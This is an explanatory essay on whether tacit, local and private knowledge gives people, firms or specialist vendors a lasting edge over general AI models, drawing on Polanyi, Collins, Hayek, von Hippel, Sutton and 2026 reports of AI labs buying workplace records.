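# Does tacit and local knowledge give a lasting advantage over general-purpose AI?

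## What tacit, local and private knowledge are, and how to test for a lasting advantage

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain through practice and cannot fully put into words. Local knowledge consists of the facts, habits and exceptions that hold only in one firm, place or person's life. Private data are records that only their owner can read or license. General models are large AI models that companies train on broad data and sell for any task. Much of what people know at work never enters that data.

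The maker of a specialised system (a product for one field or firm), the maker of a personalised system (one that adapts to a single user), or a person with twenty years in the job may have such knowledge and so do better than a general model at some tasks. The dispute is over whether the lead lasts. A lasting advantage, which business writers call a moat, persists while general models improve and gain access to more records. The comparison here is with the frontier models of late 2026 and their successors, so a specialist product's win over a general model from 2024 is only weak evidence of a lasting advantage.

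People who argue about this often fail to distinguish the three kinds of knowledge. For example, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, attributed large firms' advantage to their relationships, data and know-how, as Angelo reported in *Satya Nadella’s biggest AI bubble warning yet* (2026). But a firm can copy its data into a new system overnight, which it cannot do with a salesperson's relationships.

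### One client, three kinds of knowledge

Suppose an account manager has sold packaging to the same dairy company for nine years. Her employer's computers hold the contract, every invoice, several thousand emails and the brief notes she types after calls. These are private data. Neither a competitor nor a general-purpose AI model can read them, but a new colleague with a password could find out in a minute what the dairy paid for lids in 2023.

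She also knows that the dairy's loading dock shuts at noon on Fridays, that the dairy pays late every August because its accounts staff are on holiday and not because it is short of cash, and that the plant manager chooses the suppliers although the purchasing director signs. This is local knowledge, which the economist Friedrich Hayek described as dispersed among the people on the spot. Some of it is codified, meaning recorded somewhere, as the dock's hours are on a delivery form. The plant manager's influence is a hidden fact, meaning that no document states it and a reader must infer it from other records, which show that every order he questioned over nine years came back smaller. The reason for the August payments exists only in her head, because she never had cause to write it down.

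When the purchasing director says on the phone that he will have a look at an offer, she can also usually tell whether he means yes, no or a lower price, and she presses or waits accordingly. This is tacit knowledge, because if a trainee asks how she can tell, she mentions his tone of voice but can't explain further. Part of it is also local, since it concerns this one man, and part would help her with any buyer in any trade.

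The three categories overlap, but different obstacles keep each from a general model. Using private data requires permission. Learning hidden facts requires both permission and inference, and tacit knowledge may not exist in a form that anyone can hand over. Private data is also not necessarily local. A hospital group's scans are private, but the patterns in them hold for patients everywhere, so a general model whose maker licensed the scans would gain something useful far beyond that group.

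### Polanyi's claim and Autor's paradox

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who turned to philosophy. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) started from physical skills. He could say that he knew how to ride a bicycle or swim, but not how he kept his balance or stayed afloat. He opened *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) with the wording that later writers quote, "we can know more than we can tell". His example there was a familiar face, which people can recognize among a million others, usually without being able to tell how.

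Polanyi's claim about tacit knowledge is ambiguous. The philosopher Tim Thornton, in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, asks whether Polanyi meant that people cannot tell everything they know at one particular time or that they can never tell it all. A 2019 talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), *Tacit knowledge and future work debate*, similarly defines tacit knowledge as uncodified and treats whether anyone could codify it as a separate question. That question is the main one for competition with AI, because knowledge that nobody has yet written down offers much weaker protection than knowledge that nobody can write down.

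In 2014 David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, used Polanyi's claim to explain which jobs had resisted automation, and called it "Polanyi's paradox". A traditional computer program follows steps that a programmer has specified, so computers took over tasks whose rules somebody could state, including much clerical, administrative and production work. They did not take over tasks that people do well without being able to state the rules. *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (Autor, 2024) gives the examples of making a persuasive argument, choosing a treatment for a cancer patient and writing a legal brief. Food service, cleaning and security work also resisted automation because they need dexterity and common sense, but they pay badly because most adults can do them after a little training. Tacit knowledge can therefore protect a job from automation without making it well paid.

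By 2024 Autor had come to see AI as "remarkably effective at acquiring tacit knowledge", because it learns from examples, whereas programmers had needed explicit rules. His lecture slides from March 2026, *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, still use explicit and tacit knowledge to distinguish AI from traditional computing. Brookings' *Why gen AI can’t fully replace us (for now)* takes the opposite view, that generative AI cannot capture tacit knowledge because it is a predictive system calibrated on past documented data.

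These two positions are less opposed than they sound. A model can learn persuasion from the millions of persuasive letters that exist, although nobody ever wrote out the rules. No comparable set of examples exists for one purchasing director's tone of voice, unless somebody recorded the calls. If somebody did, the model may have enough to learn from. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), a language model drew out tutors' tacit knowledge from recorded conversations. People have therefore recorded more of their knowledge than they have put into words, and Autor and Brookings disagree largely about how much more.

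### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins came to the subject in the 1970s, when he visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a new design of gas laser that American laboratories had already made to work. Thornton recounts that no scientist succeeded from written sources alone, and that everyone who did succeed had learned something crucial through personal contact. Even a scientist who had one working laser found it surprisingly difficult to build a second.

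Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, later divided what such people know into relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe if someone made the effort. Collins writes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of the book, that it is tacit "for no deep reason". People may be keeping it secret, or they may not mention it because they don't realise the other person needs to know it. Collins thinks much of what the laser builders knew was of this kind. The account manager's explanation for the August payments is another example, since a colleague could learn it by asking one question.

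Somatic tacit knowledge is the ability to do something with the body and brain without being able to describe how. The standard example is balancing on a bicycle. According to Polanyi's formula, a rider moving at speed v must correct a lean at angle α by steering into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. No human rides by this formula, but Collins remarks that a robot with much faster reactions might. He therefore considers somatic knowledge explainable in principle, even if the explanation doesn't help a learner.

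Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people draw on it by living there. Balancing on a bicycle is somatic, but riding it through traffic is collective, because it depends on what other road users expect. Collins also gives the rules of language as an example. He grants that machines can do much of a master baker's work, but holds that they cannot judge how far a finished loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. He says that nobody can make such knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", but does not mean this as a prophecy.

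He also insists that the three kinds usually occur together, so sorting whole occupations into them would be a mistake. The account manager uses all three in one phone call. She knows something about August that she never passed on, she notices a hesitation without knowing what she heard, and she senses how hard a supplier in that trade can push before it becomes rude.

Collins grades three kinds of tacit knowledge by how strongly they resist explanation: relational (weak), somatic (medium) and collective (strong). General models may not acquire them in that order, because they can sometimes imitate knowledge that people can't fully explain. Collins counts the rules of language as collective knowledge, and nobody has spelled them all out, yet language models follow them fluently after training on what society has written.

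Thornton's main objection to Collins is that Collins confuses a person's knowledge with the task the knowledge is for. A skilled typist knows where the keys are without being able to list them, and her knowledge stays just as tacit when an engineer builds a machine that types. This seems right as philosophy, but in a labour market the typist competes with the machine's output, so she can lose her advantage while her knowledge remains tacit. Testing whether an advantage lasts therefore requires comparing how well the person and the machine perform the task.

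### How a general model can come to hold such knowledge

An AI system can acquire knowledge by four main routes. Training adjusts a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, until it predicts a very large body of data well. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as a firm's past negotiations. In retrieval, software finds records relevant to a question when a user asks it and adds them to the model's input, without changing the weights. Stored memory is similar, but the system itself saves the records, as notes or history from earlier sessions, and supplies them in later ones.

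Training and retrieval have different weaknesses. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) points out that knowledge from training is stored implicitly in the model's weights, which makes it expensive to update and hard to trace to a source. Retrieval moves that knowledge to an outside store. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026), a paper on supplying models with private knowledge, describes fine-tuning as costly to repeat and liable to damage a model's general abilities, because new learning can overwrite old. It calls retrieval complex and fragile, because the software has to find the right passages and the model has to handle a long input.

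Suppose the dairy appoints a new purchasing director on Monday. A retrieval system can use that fact on Tuesday if someone files the email. A fine-tuned model will keep reproducing habits suited to the old director until the firm retrains it. But training may work better for a faint pattern spread across nine years of calls, because no single record contains it.

### A four-way comparison

A fair test needs to compare performance on the same tasks by (a) a general model alone, (b) the same model with access to the relevant records, (c) the model after further training on those records, and (d) an experienced person. The difference between a and b measures the value of access, the difference between b and c measures the value of training, and the difference between c and d roughly measures the value of what nobody recorded.

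Contestant c, the fine-tuned model, should have the same access to records as b, the general model. Comparing them without equal access can help a firm choose between two products, but it doesn't isolate the value of training, because it mixes the gain from training with the loss from not having the records.

Part of this design has already been used in medicine. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested a general model and a medically fine-tuned one on the same US medical licensing questions, each with and without retrieval from a textbook-style collection. Fine-tuning significantly outperformed retrieval, and retrieval did not significantly help either model. The models had only four billion parameters, so the result may well not carry over to frontier models, and textbook medicine is neither local nor private knowledge.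 The design is still useful because its four conditions separate the effect of access to information from the effect of training, though it included no human participants for comparison.

The table below applies the full comparison to the account manager. The scores are invented and show the number of good decisions out of 100 about the dairy's account, such as when to offer a discount and whom to call first. In the second column, contestants a, b and c all use a newer generation of general model, while the records and the manager stay the same.

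| Invented scores | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| (a) General model alone | 40 | 46 |
| (b) Same model with access to the records | 55 | 65 |
| (c) Same model with access, further trained on the records | 68 | 68 |
| (d) Experienced account manager | 80 | 80 |
| Value of access (a to b) | 15 | 19 |
| Value of training (b to c) | 13 | 3 |
| What nobody recorded (c to d) | 12 | 12 |

The gap between the bare model and the manager has fallen only from 40 points to 34, but the value of training has nearly vanished. The newer model learns from reading the files almost everything the older one needed extra training to learn, so a company that sells fine-tuned models for packaging sales is in trouble. Access to the files has become worth more, because the newer model gets more out of them. The last gap has not changed. In this invented case, the records can take any model only as far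 as 68, and the other 12 decisions depend on things like the August holidays and the director's tone of voice.

Real results will be messier, especially between c and d, because a trained model and a person differ in more than what they know. For example, the manager may forget a clause on page thirty of the contract that the model takes into account. If the model gains six decisions by reading thoroughly and loses eighteen because it lacks her knowledge, the gap is still 12, which understates what she knows. The gap can also overstate what she knows if the model has read the right records but reasons badly about them. Testing a newer model on the same records helps to tell these cases apart, because if the gap shrinks, part of it didn't come from missing records. It also helps to score decisions on which the files contain some evidence separately from those on which they contain none.

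The category "what nobody recorded" isn't permanent, either. The manager's employer could start taping calls next month, and some of the 12 points would then come within reach of b and c.

### Vendor, firm or worker

A lead over general models may belong to an AI vendor, to the firm that uses AI, or to the worker, and these three have competing interests. The account manager can take her understanding of the purchasing director to a rival packaging company, but the invoices and emails stay with her employer. A specialised vendor may own neither her knowledge nor those records and still have a lead, if it has trained a model on many clients' records and the general models have not caught up.

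Nadella has distinguished the firm from its AI vendor on one occasion and from its workers on another. In January 2026, heise online's *Microsoft CEO Nadella* reported that he, speaking at Davos, called a company sovereign if it can put its data and implicit knowledge into the weights of its own AI models. According to The Free Press Journal's *You can never offload human learning*, his June essay used "human capital" for the knowledge, judgment and relationships of a company's people, and "token capital" for the AI capability that the company builds and owns. In July he warned that firms pay for AI in cash and also feed it their know-how. The Next Web's *Nadella says you pay for AI twice* noted Microsoft's own part in building that arrangement. Microsoft sells the systems a firm would use to follow his advice, so he isn't a neutral source, but these distinctions are still useful.

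Each gap in the four-way comparison tends to favour a different party. A large value of access favours whoever controls the records, usually the firm. A large value of training favours whoever owns the trained weights, either the firm or a vendor, depending on the contract. The last gap favours the worker for as long as her knowledge stays unrecorded. If her employer records the calls and trains a model on them, some of her advantage passes to the firm. If the contract also lets the vendor train on the recordings, some of it passes to the vendor, and perhaps to rival packaging companies that buy the vendor's next model.

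## The case that local and unspoken knowledge keeps its advantage

People who expect local and tacit knowledge to keep its advantage rely on an argument that is older than modern AI. It has four premises:

1. Much of the knowledge behind good decisions concerns one place, firm or person, and the people there each hold only a piece of it.
2. Circumstances keep changing, so a copy of this knowledge soon goes out of date.
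3. Moving the knowledge elsewhere is expensive, partly because nobody can tell beforehand which details will matter.
4. The world is too big for one model to hold everything relevant to all the places where people use it.

Supporters of this view conclude that people and systems that work and keep learning on the spot will continue to make better local decisions than a general model. They expect this lead to survive improvements in the models, because greater intelligence is no substitute for knowing local facts. A genius who has never dealt with a particular dairy doesn't know that its loading dock shuts at noon on Fridays.

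### Hayek's "man on the spot"

Hayek wrote *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) in response to economists who thought a planning board with enough information could run a whole economy. He granted that a committee of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but argued that it would still lack "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who earns his living by filling cargo steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. The shipper may know no general rule that the experts don't, but he knows which ship has room this week. A general-purpose AI model resembles Hayek's committee because it may contain better general knowledge of selling than most salespeople have, but lack information about a particular business, such as a local dairy.

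Hayek thought that changing circumstances mattered as much as the dispersal of knowledge. If circumstances stayed the same, a planner could gather the facts once and stick to a plan, but managers adjust every day to things they did not know the day before. How much of an advantage this gives local people depends on how often the centre updates its information. Suppose that 5% of the facts about a firm's clients change each month. If the firm relies on a model's training for these facts and retrains it every six months, about 14% of them will be out of date on average. If someone files the changes promptly and the model reads the files every day, the figure will be about 0.1%.

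Hayek also argued that statistics cannot convey local knowledge to a central authority. To compile them, officials lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter to a particular decision. He concluded that decisions should stay with the "man on the spot", who learns what he needs about the rest of the economy from prices. When tin becomes scarce, its users don't need to know why, because the higher price is enough to make them use less of it.

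Hayek's point about statistics has weakened the most since 1945. A planning board then had to work from totals, whereas a general model can read several thousand emails one by one if it has access to them. The loss of detail he described is no longer inevitable for anything that people have recorded. His points about change and unrecorded knowledge still hold.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, turned Hayek's argument into a mathematical model, which adds a point about incentives. Take a café chain in which each local manager has knowledge that headquarters cannot take from her, and in which her café's oven is useless without that knowledge. The parties divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each of them the average of what she adds over all the orders in which they could join the business. The manager's reward for learning the neighbourhood's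 tastes then has three parts:

- one third of what her effort adds when everybody takes part
- one sixth of what it adds when she works with headquarters alone
- one half of what it adds when she works by herself

If headquarters owns the oven, the last part is zero. If her effort would add $12,000 in every arrangement, she gains $6,000 when headquarters owns the oven and $12,000 when she owns it. She therefore has more reason to learn when she owns it, and headquarters' incentives are the same either way, so the business does better under her ownership.

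All of this assumes that headquarters cannot take her knowledge, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig go on to argue that AI undermines that assumption. Their model is therefore most useful for showing what the local advantage depends on. Hitzig also has an interest to declare, as their slides list OpenAI among Hitzig's affiliations.

### Von Hippel's sticky information

*"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (von Hippel, 1994) defines the stickiness of a piece of information as the extra spending needed to get it to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use. Hayek did not measure this cost. Von Hippel says information can be sticky because it is tacit, but also because there is too much of it to send, the receiver lacks the background to use it, or the owner charges for it.

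The amount of information matters because the person passing it on often can't tell which part is important. Von Hippel quotes a scientist whom Collins had interviewed about copying a gravity-wave detector. The scientist said that the critical thing might be how the builder glued on his sensors, and that the builder might forget to mention that his technician always put a copy of the *Physical Review* on top of them as a weight.

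Von Hippel found the same difficulty in factories. He and Marcie Tyre studied 27 breakdowns of machines that assemble circuit boards. Engineers drove two to three hours between the development lab and the plant, and the work moved from one to the other about twice per breakdown on average, and up to seven times. No single fact they needed was very expensive to send. But they couldn't tell which facts they needed until they had tried things at the plant, and sending everything would have meant sending practically the whole factory environment. This is von Hippel's best evidence for a lasting advantage, because an engineer who can email any measurement for free still has to know which one to send.

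He cites a study by David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg of the projects that three large American research contractors took on between 1900 and 1940. These contractors are a close parallel to general-purpose AI because they had broad expertise and worked for anyone who paid. Most of their projects needed little knowledge specific to the client, and Mowery and Rosenberg inferred that clients used their own laboratories for work that needed more of it.

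Von Hippel took his figures for the cost of transfer from David Teece's study of 26 international technology projects. Transferring know-how accounted for between 2% and 59% of a project's total cost, and 19% on average, even though both sides cooperated fully. Transfer can therefore be expensive, but these companies paid for it and transferred the know-how. However, the sample could not include transfers that companies never attempted because they would have cost too much.

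### Javed and Sutton's big world

Even if knowledge could be transferred without effort, an AI system would still need somewhere to store it all. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), address this problem with what they call the big world hypothesis. According to Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023), it holds that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, the system that has to act in it.

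In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton argues that the world must be more complex than any one mind because it contains many other minds. An agent therefore has to rely on severe approximations. It will do best with one that fits the part of the world it is in, and it has to keep learning because it cannot know beforehand which part that will be. Sutton criticizes large language models because their weights never change while people use them.

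Bigger computers may not solve this. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports Javed and Sutton's argument that more computing power also lets an agent sense the world in finer detail, which gives it more to model. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* goes further and treats an agent of any capacity as limited because it is part of its environment. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* also describes a rival view, the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models trained on different data converge on the same underlying picture of reality. If that is right, a model with enough varied training should cope in places it has never seen.

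For the account manager, though, the two hypotheses are easier to reconcile than they seem. Even a perfect understanding of how businesses work does not include when this dairy's accounts staff go on holiday. But a model's weights do not have to store that fact if software can add the right note to its input. When the Sequoia interviewer said that assistants already keep memories about her, Sutton again answered that their weights never change. His answer is convincing only if reading notes is a poor substitute for learning, which experiments would have to test.

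The hypothesis doesn't favour people over machines either. An AI system that kept learning inside a packaging company would also fit its surroundings, and might gain the advantage the account manager has now. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually.

### Who makes the case in 2026

Ioannis Antonoglou, co-founder and chief technology officer of Reflection AI, made a version of this argument to the news site Semafor in October 2026. According to Neely (2026), *Data captures the output, not the work (Semafor)*, he thinks missing data is the obstacle to rebuilding companies around AI. Companies keep their transactions, documents and finished work, but almost never a record of the work itself, because much of the context passes when "we jump on a call, or someone shared something or said something". He expects companies to take "maybe a decade or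 two decades" to rethink how they work. His forecast of a long delay is weaker than a claim that the advantage will last. He also sells the open-weight models (which customers can download and run themselves) that he hopes companies will use for the rebuilding.

Avini and Trez (2026), in *Corporate Language Model (CLM)*, claim that tacit knowledge, "properly captured and governed, constitutes a firm's most durable executable asset". They argue that a general model lacks information about how a particular firm makes decisions, or even what that firm means by a "qualified opportunity". They propose a system that gathers this knowledge into a structured store, which they expect to become more valuable the more the firm uses it. They offer little support so far, calling their work a position paper and leaving validation to future research, although a Brazilian hospital has put three of the system's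 six planned stages into operation. Avini works at Care Intelligence as well as at a university, so he probably has a commercial interest in the design.

Much of what Avini and Trez call tacit knowledge is in chat threads, voice notes and the margins of PDFs. A general-purpose model could read this scattered private data if the firm let it. If the firm's advantage lasts, that is largely because the firm controls who can read the data.

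Nadella (2026), in *A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable*, is less confident that the knowledge is safe without deliberate effort. He warns that models "can continuously absorb the expertise of humans and organizations and commoditize it". His remedy is for each firm to build a "learning loop", in which it trains models on records of its own work and uses private tests to check whether they improve the results it cares about. He expects the firms that start soonest to gain an advantage that rivals will struggle to copy, however capable new models become. His test of a firm's control is whether it can replace the general model without losing the "company veteran" expertise built on top of it.

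This fits awkwardly with his remarks at Davos in January. In Digital Watch's transcript, *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft* (2026), he says he wants a firm's tacit knowledge to be stored in weights that the firm controls. However, weights tuned for one model generally don't work in another. To pass his June test, a firm would have to keep the records and tests it needs to train the replacement, and these would be the lasting asset. Microsoft hopes to sell the infrastructure for this. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, he said he wants to build a shared platform on which every company can run its own loop.

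Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine care about individuals more than firms. Their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* warns that once AI makes ordinary people's labour unnecessary, powerful people may stop looking after them. In *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society*, Drago and Laine (2025) quote Hayek at length and call tacit knowledge "the bedrock for maintaining human relevance". They define it as knowledge that is visible to some individual but invisible to society as a whole, so they mean something closer to local knowledge. Their example is knowing that your neighbours keep wishing for a coffee shop. They write that a central AI would need a camera on every corner and a microphone on every person to collect all such knowledge, and that people would resist.

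Drago and Laine founded Workshop Labs to train a model for each person on that person's own knowledge. They describe its aim as helping people pass their skills to private AIs that they control. The company has since joined Thinking Machines, an AI company where both men now work, so they too have a commercial interest. Under their plan, a person's bargaining power would come to depend on keeping control of the model's weights, because anyone who obtained them could copy the know-how the model holds.

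Some who hold a similar view, such as Strauss (2026), have no obvious product to sell. In *Where Does Intelligence Reside?*, Strauss contrasts the intelligence of language models, which he calls inert and centralised in their weights, with the decentralised intelligence of markets. But Avini and Trez, Nadella, and Drago and Laine all propose to capture the knowledge they describe as valuable. They would have little reason to do so if nobody could transfer it.

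### Does the cost of transfer stay high?

Hayek and von Hippel show that moving local knowledge has a cost. Local knowledge gives a lasting advantage only if this cost stays above the benefit of moving it, and von Hippel denied that the cost is fixed. For example, he noted that the travel industry had spent heavily to put airline schedules and hotel reservations into databases that customers could search.

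In his account, firms pay to make information easier to move when they expect to use it often. Suppose that interviewing the account manager and writing up what she knows costs $2,000, and that the notes save $50 each time a colleague handles the dairy. The firm recovers its money after 40 uses. Colleagues would use the general pricing rules that often in a week, but they might never use notes on the plant manager's habits 40 times. If software that listens to her calls can write the same notes for $100, two uses are enough. As recording knowledge gets cheaper, the advantage should therefore shrink, first for the knowledge that firms reuse most and last for knowledge of one-off circumstances.

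Von Hippel also described a case in which wider access to general knowledge made local knowledge more important. Chip manufacturers put their production know-how into design software, and customers, who knew what the chips were for, took over the design of custom chips. General models may have a similar effect by making expertise in law or programming cheap everywhere, so that suppliers differ mainly in how well they know their clients. That would raise the value of local knowledge for as long as it stays hard to capture.

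People can also deliberately keep their knowledge expensive to collect. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard describes an experiment in which half the workers watched a video about how data on their behaviour is used to train AI, while the others watched one that did not mention AI training. When offered $10 for their past survey answers, 41% of the first group refused, compared with 25% of the second. Survey answers are very different from trade secrets, but the result suggests that workers who understand that a recording will be used to train AI will charge more for it or hold back.

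Hardly anyone disputes that knowledge is scattered, so the evidence that matters concerns the other premises. Most of it is about how hard knowledge is to transfer. A benchmark in which models infer hidden facts from company files measures the difficulty that remains after a firm has granted access. Studies of AI trained on experts' behaviour test whether tacit skill can be transferred without anybody explaining it. Reports from companies that have deployed AI are relevant both to the difficulty of transfer and to how knowledge changes, since somebody has to keep the records up to date.

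Comparing specialist or personalised models with a general model that has the same records helps test the big world premise. If the extra training adds little, the general model had enough room in its weights. Wages and hiring are direct evidence about the conclusion, because employers would have less reason to pay extra for experience if they could get the same knowledge from a model.

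## The case that general models close the gap

People who expect general models to catch up mostly accept that useful knowledge is scattered and partly unspoken. They give three separate reasons why this will stop mattering:

- General methods that use more computing power overtake built-in expertise.
- A system can learn a skill from examples, so nobody has to explain it.
- More work leaves a record every year, and a general model can read the records.

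One of these can be right while another is wrong. For instance, a model might learn to judge buyers' moods from recorded calls and still be useless to a supplier whose clients refuse to be recorded.

### More computing power

Richard Sutton makes the argument from computing power, although his big world hypothesis supports the other side. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and found the same pattern in one field after another. Researchers build their own understanding into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a rival method eventually overtakes theirs by using far more computation for search and learning. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, with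 programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract.

If the pattern carries over, a vendor that tunes a model for packaging sales is in the same position as the chess researchers. Its product will be better for a while, until a general model does the same job without the tuning. The gains that small medical models got from specialist training would fit the early part of Sutton's sequence, when specialist knowledge still helps.

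But Sutton was writing about methods, and local knowledge consists largely of facts. Once a chess program has the complete rules, it can improve by playing itself, without any more facts from outside. A model could not learn local facts this way, such as why the dairy pays late every August.

Sutton's argument is also awkward to cite in support of today's language models. He ends by asking for agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and a model trained on human writing contains much of what people have discovered. *The Bitter Lesson* is therefore strong evidence against hand-built expertise, but weaker evidence against fine-tuning, which is itself a general learning method applied to more data.

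*A Knowledge-Sharing Model of LLMs* (tecunningham, 2025) sets out an economic model in which people differ in which questions they can answer, and chatbots even out any advantage that rests on those differences. In this model, the account manager would lose whatever lead she has in food-packaging law, but she would keep her advantage from knowing about the plant manager's influence until a chatbot could answer questions about him.

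### Learning without explanations

Autor came to accept that learning from examples overcomes Polanyi's paradox. The examples need to show the situation and what the expert did, preferably with the result. Suppose a packaging company has recordings of 4,000 calls in which a buyer said he would have a look at an offer, and knows which calls led to an order. A model can learn to predict which calls lead to orders without anyone describing what a reluctant yes sounds like.

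Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite systems that have learned in this way, including driverless fleets that learn from their driving data and software that picks up experts' working habits from transcripts and eye-tracking. They also cite vision systems, one of which recognises faces, Polanyi's own example of tacit knowledge.

Such a system can also outperform the people it learned from. It will copy account managers' mistakes if it learns only to imitate them, but if it also learns which calls led to orders, it may learn that pressing a hesitant buyer loses sales, even if every manager in the firm believes the opposite.

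The number of examples limits how local this learning can be. Suppose "I'll have a look" leads to an order half the time. If a company estimates that rate from n calls, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / n). That is less than one percentage point with 4,000 calls, but about 8 points with the 40 that this purchasing director has made, and it was 25 points with his first four. A company with enough recordings could learn the general part of the skill quite precisely, but it would know much less about this director.

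But the account manager has heard only the same 40 calls as the model. If she reads the client better than it does, she must need fewer examples or have seen him where nobody was recording, such as at lunch. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig grant that people often learn more than AI from a few examples, as when a toddler recognises an elephant after seeing a couple of pictures. They expect AI to improve at this, which would leave her only the advantage of having seen the client in unrecorded settings.

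### When headquarters can copy what the manager knows

In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's example, a café chain does better under local ownership because headquarters cannot take over what a manager knows. They then suppose that AI makes her knowledge transferable, so headquarters can own both the oven and the knowledge. The result depends on λ and α. λ is how many times more value her effort adds when headquarters coordinates both cafés in a two-café chain than when it works with hers alone. α is the share of her effort's value that she could still produce without headquarters.

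Suppose her effort adds $12,000 when she and headquarters run only her café, and α is 0.2. This example leaves out the part of her reward that is the same whoever owns the café. If she owns it, she gets a sixth of the $12,000 plus half of the $2,400 she could produce alone, or $3,200. If headquarters owns both cafés, she gets nothing for working alone, but the sixth grows to $2,000 × λ. Once λ exceeds 1.6, she has more reason to learn under central ownership. In general, central ownership is certain to produce more when λ > 1 + 3α, because headquarters' incentives improve as well.

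Headquarters must also be able to keep track of what it owns. With 100 similar cafés and α again at 0.2, if headquarters can follow only ten of them, coordination has to multiply the value of local effort by about 12 before central ownership is guaranteed to be better in the model. If AI lets headquarters follow all 100, a factor of about 1.2 is enough. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger firms and less autonomy for local managers.

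Their best illustration comes from the 1980s, when the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to decide when each shop should mix dough, call in extra staff or hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, a co-founder, said that "the manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan". Cookie shops suit this approach unusually well because they make the same decisions every day and the till records the results. The software was also specialised, so the example shows that a firm replaced local judgment, but not that a general model would do it best.

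The economist Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that tacit knowledge could move the other way, from headquarters to local owners. In a franchise, he notes, the manual already covers many local decisions, while headquarters holds much of the skill in marketing and supply chains. A café owner who could get that skill from AI might not need the chain. This is a good objection to the prediction that power will move to the centre, but Goldfarb still accepts that AI can move tacit knowledge.

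### What AI developers are buying

AI developers are paying for knowledge that public text lacks. They hire doctors, lawyers and bankers to write tasks and grade models' answers, which supplies examples and feedback. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) cites a *60 Minutes* report that typical pay is between $20 and $200 an hour. Mercor, a company that recruits these specialists, says it pays out more than $2 million a day. In September 2025 Elon Musk's xAI dismissed at least 500 people, saying it no longer needed most of its generalist tutors and would hire specialist tutors faster. xAI apparently needed more specialised knowledge from people than before.

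Developers also build simulated workplaces, or "reinforcement learning gyms", in which agents practise office tasks. The aim is to give them the unlimited practice that made self-play so effective in Go. One supplier, micro1, sells a mock holding company called Roots. The supplier's head, Ali Ansari, says in beSpacific's *AI’s New Training Data* that AI companies have realised they need the "noise" of real workplaces to test models accurately. According to Gizmodo, The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending up to $1 billion on such gyms.

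Some of the data on how people do their jobs comes from failed companies. In August 2026, Google won a bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines' internal records with a bid of $10 million, according to Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026). The records included about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams chats, so Google offered less than two cents a message. 财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), a Chinese report on this trade, explains why such archives are useful. A support ticket may show that an employee couldn't log in, a chat may show how engineers found the cause, an email may describe the solution, and the code archive may contain the repair. Together, these records form a worked example of the job, even though nobody set out to document it.

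However, the Spirit deal requires the removal of anything that identifies a person. Ars Technica's *Flight attendants freaked out* (2026) reports that a court-appointed ombudsman would oversee the removal and that Google agreed never to re-identify anyone intentionally. A model could learn from such records how airline staff deal with a late supplier, but it should not learn which supplier's manager to call. Knowing whom to call would be useless anyway now that the airline has closed. Google is paying for the general patterns in private data, so the purchase is weak evidence about whether a general model can acquire local knowledge that is still in use.

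Records from working companies would be more revealing, and brokers are trying to buy those too. Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026) describes offers of $350,000 to $1.8 million for a company's emails, documents and chats. The brokers also claim that AI labs' spending on private data exceeds $45 billion, but they have an obvious reason to make the market sound large. Nobody outside the labs knows how well the data works. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026) notes that no company has released tests comparing training on real workplace data with the alternatives.

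In April 2026, Meta began to log its staff's keystrokes, mouse movements and clicks, explaining that "our models need real examples of how people actually use them". The skills included choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Almost anyone could explain these skills, though people rarely have a reason to. Staff could not opt out at first, and more than 1,800 signed a petition against the programme. Meta suspended it in June after an engineer found that people across the company could open the recordings. It had not restarted the programme by September, and has not said whether it trained any model on the recordings.

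### Where learning from examples works

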